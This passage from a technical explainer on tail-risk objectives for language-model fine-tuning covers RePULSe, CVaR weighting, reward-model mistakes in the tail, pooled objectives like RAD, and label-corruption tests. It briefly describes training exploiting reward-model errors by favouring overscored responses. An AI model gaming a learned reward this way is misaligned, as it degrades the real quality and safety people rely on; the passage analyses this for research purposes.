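In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed one prompt with at most two tokens, so the total probability of swear words could be calculated exactly. Standard methods lowered this probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended at a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. RePULSe needs about twice as many samples per step, so it ran for half as many updates in this comparison. Zhao and colleagues also report that RePULSe had a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs in their larger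 experiments.

### When the tail contains the reward model's mistakes

A reward model's mistakes can fill the tail, as wrong labels can in classification. If 1% of responses get very low scores because they are harmful and another 2% get equally low scores by mistake, the mistakes receive two-thirds of the weight under CVaR at α = 0.03. Harmful responses that the reward model scores highly fall outside the tail, and RePULSe's second model would not target them either. Risk-seeking training on a learned reward instead favours responses whose scores are too high. A program that checks mathematical answers makes far fewer scoring errors.

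Pooled objectives have a further problem when rewards are learned from human comparisons. People compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices determine only differences in reward within a prompt. If 5 were added to every reward for one prompt, the rewards would fit the choices equally well. This shift is harmless when the OCE is computed separately for each prompt, because that prompt's OCE just rises by 5. But when the tail is pooled over prompts, as in RAD, the shift can move all of that prompt's responses into or out of the tail.

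Montero and colleagues tested a simple kind of error by replacing half of the labels on the weakest criterion with wrong ones. Taking the lowest criterion gave the corrupted criterion 2.1 times the weight it would have had under equal weighting, and the soft minimum gave it 1.2 times. HealthBench scores hardly changed, but these errors were random, so a model could not learn to exploit them. Liu and colleagues used a separate language model to judge their models' responses. On the safety task, it almost always chose the conditioned model's responses over the untrained model's, which suggests that the improvement was not just an artefact of the cost model. They had no human ratings, which they acknowledge are needed to find out whether lower measured harm means less harm to people.
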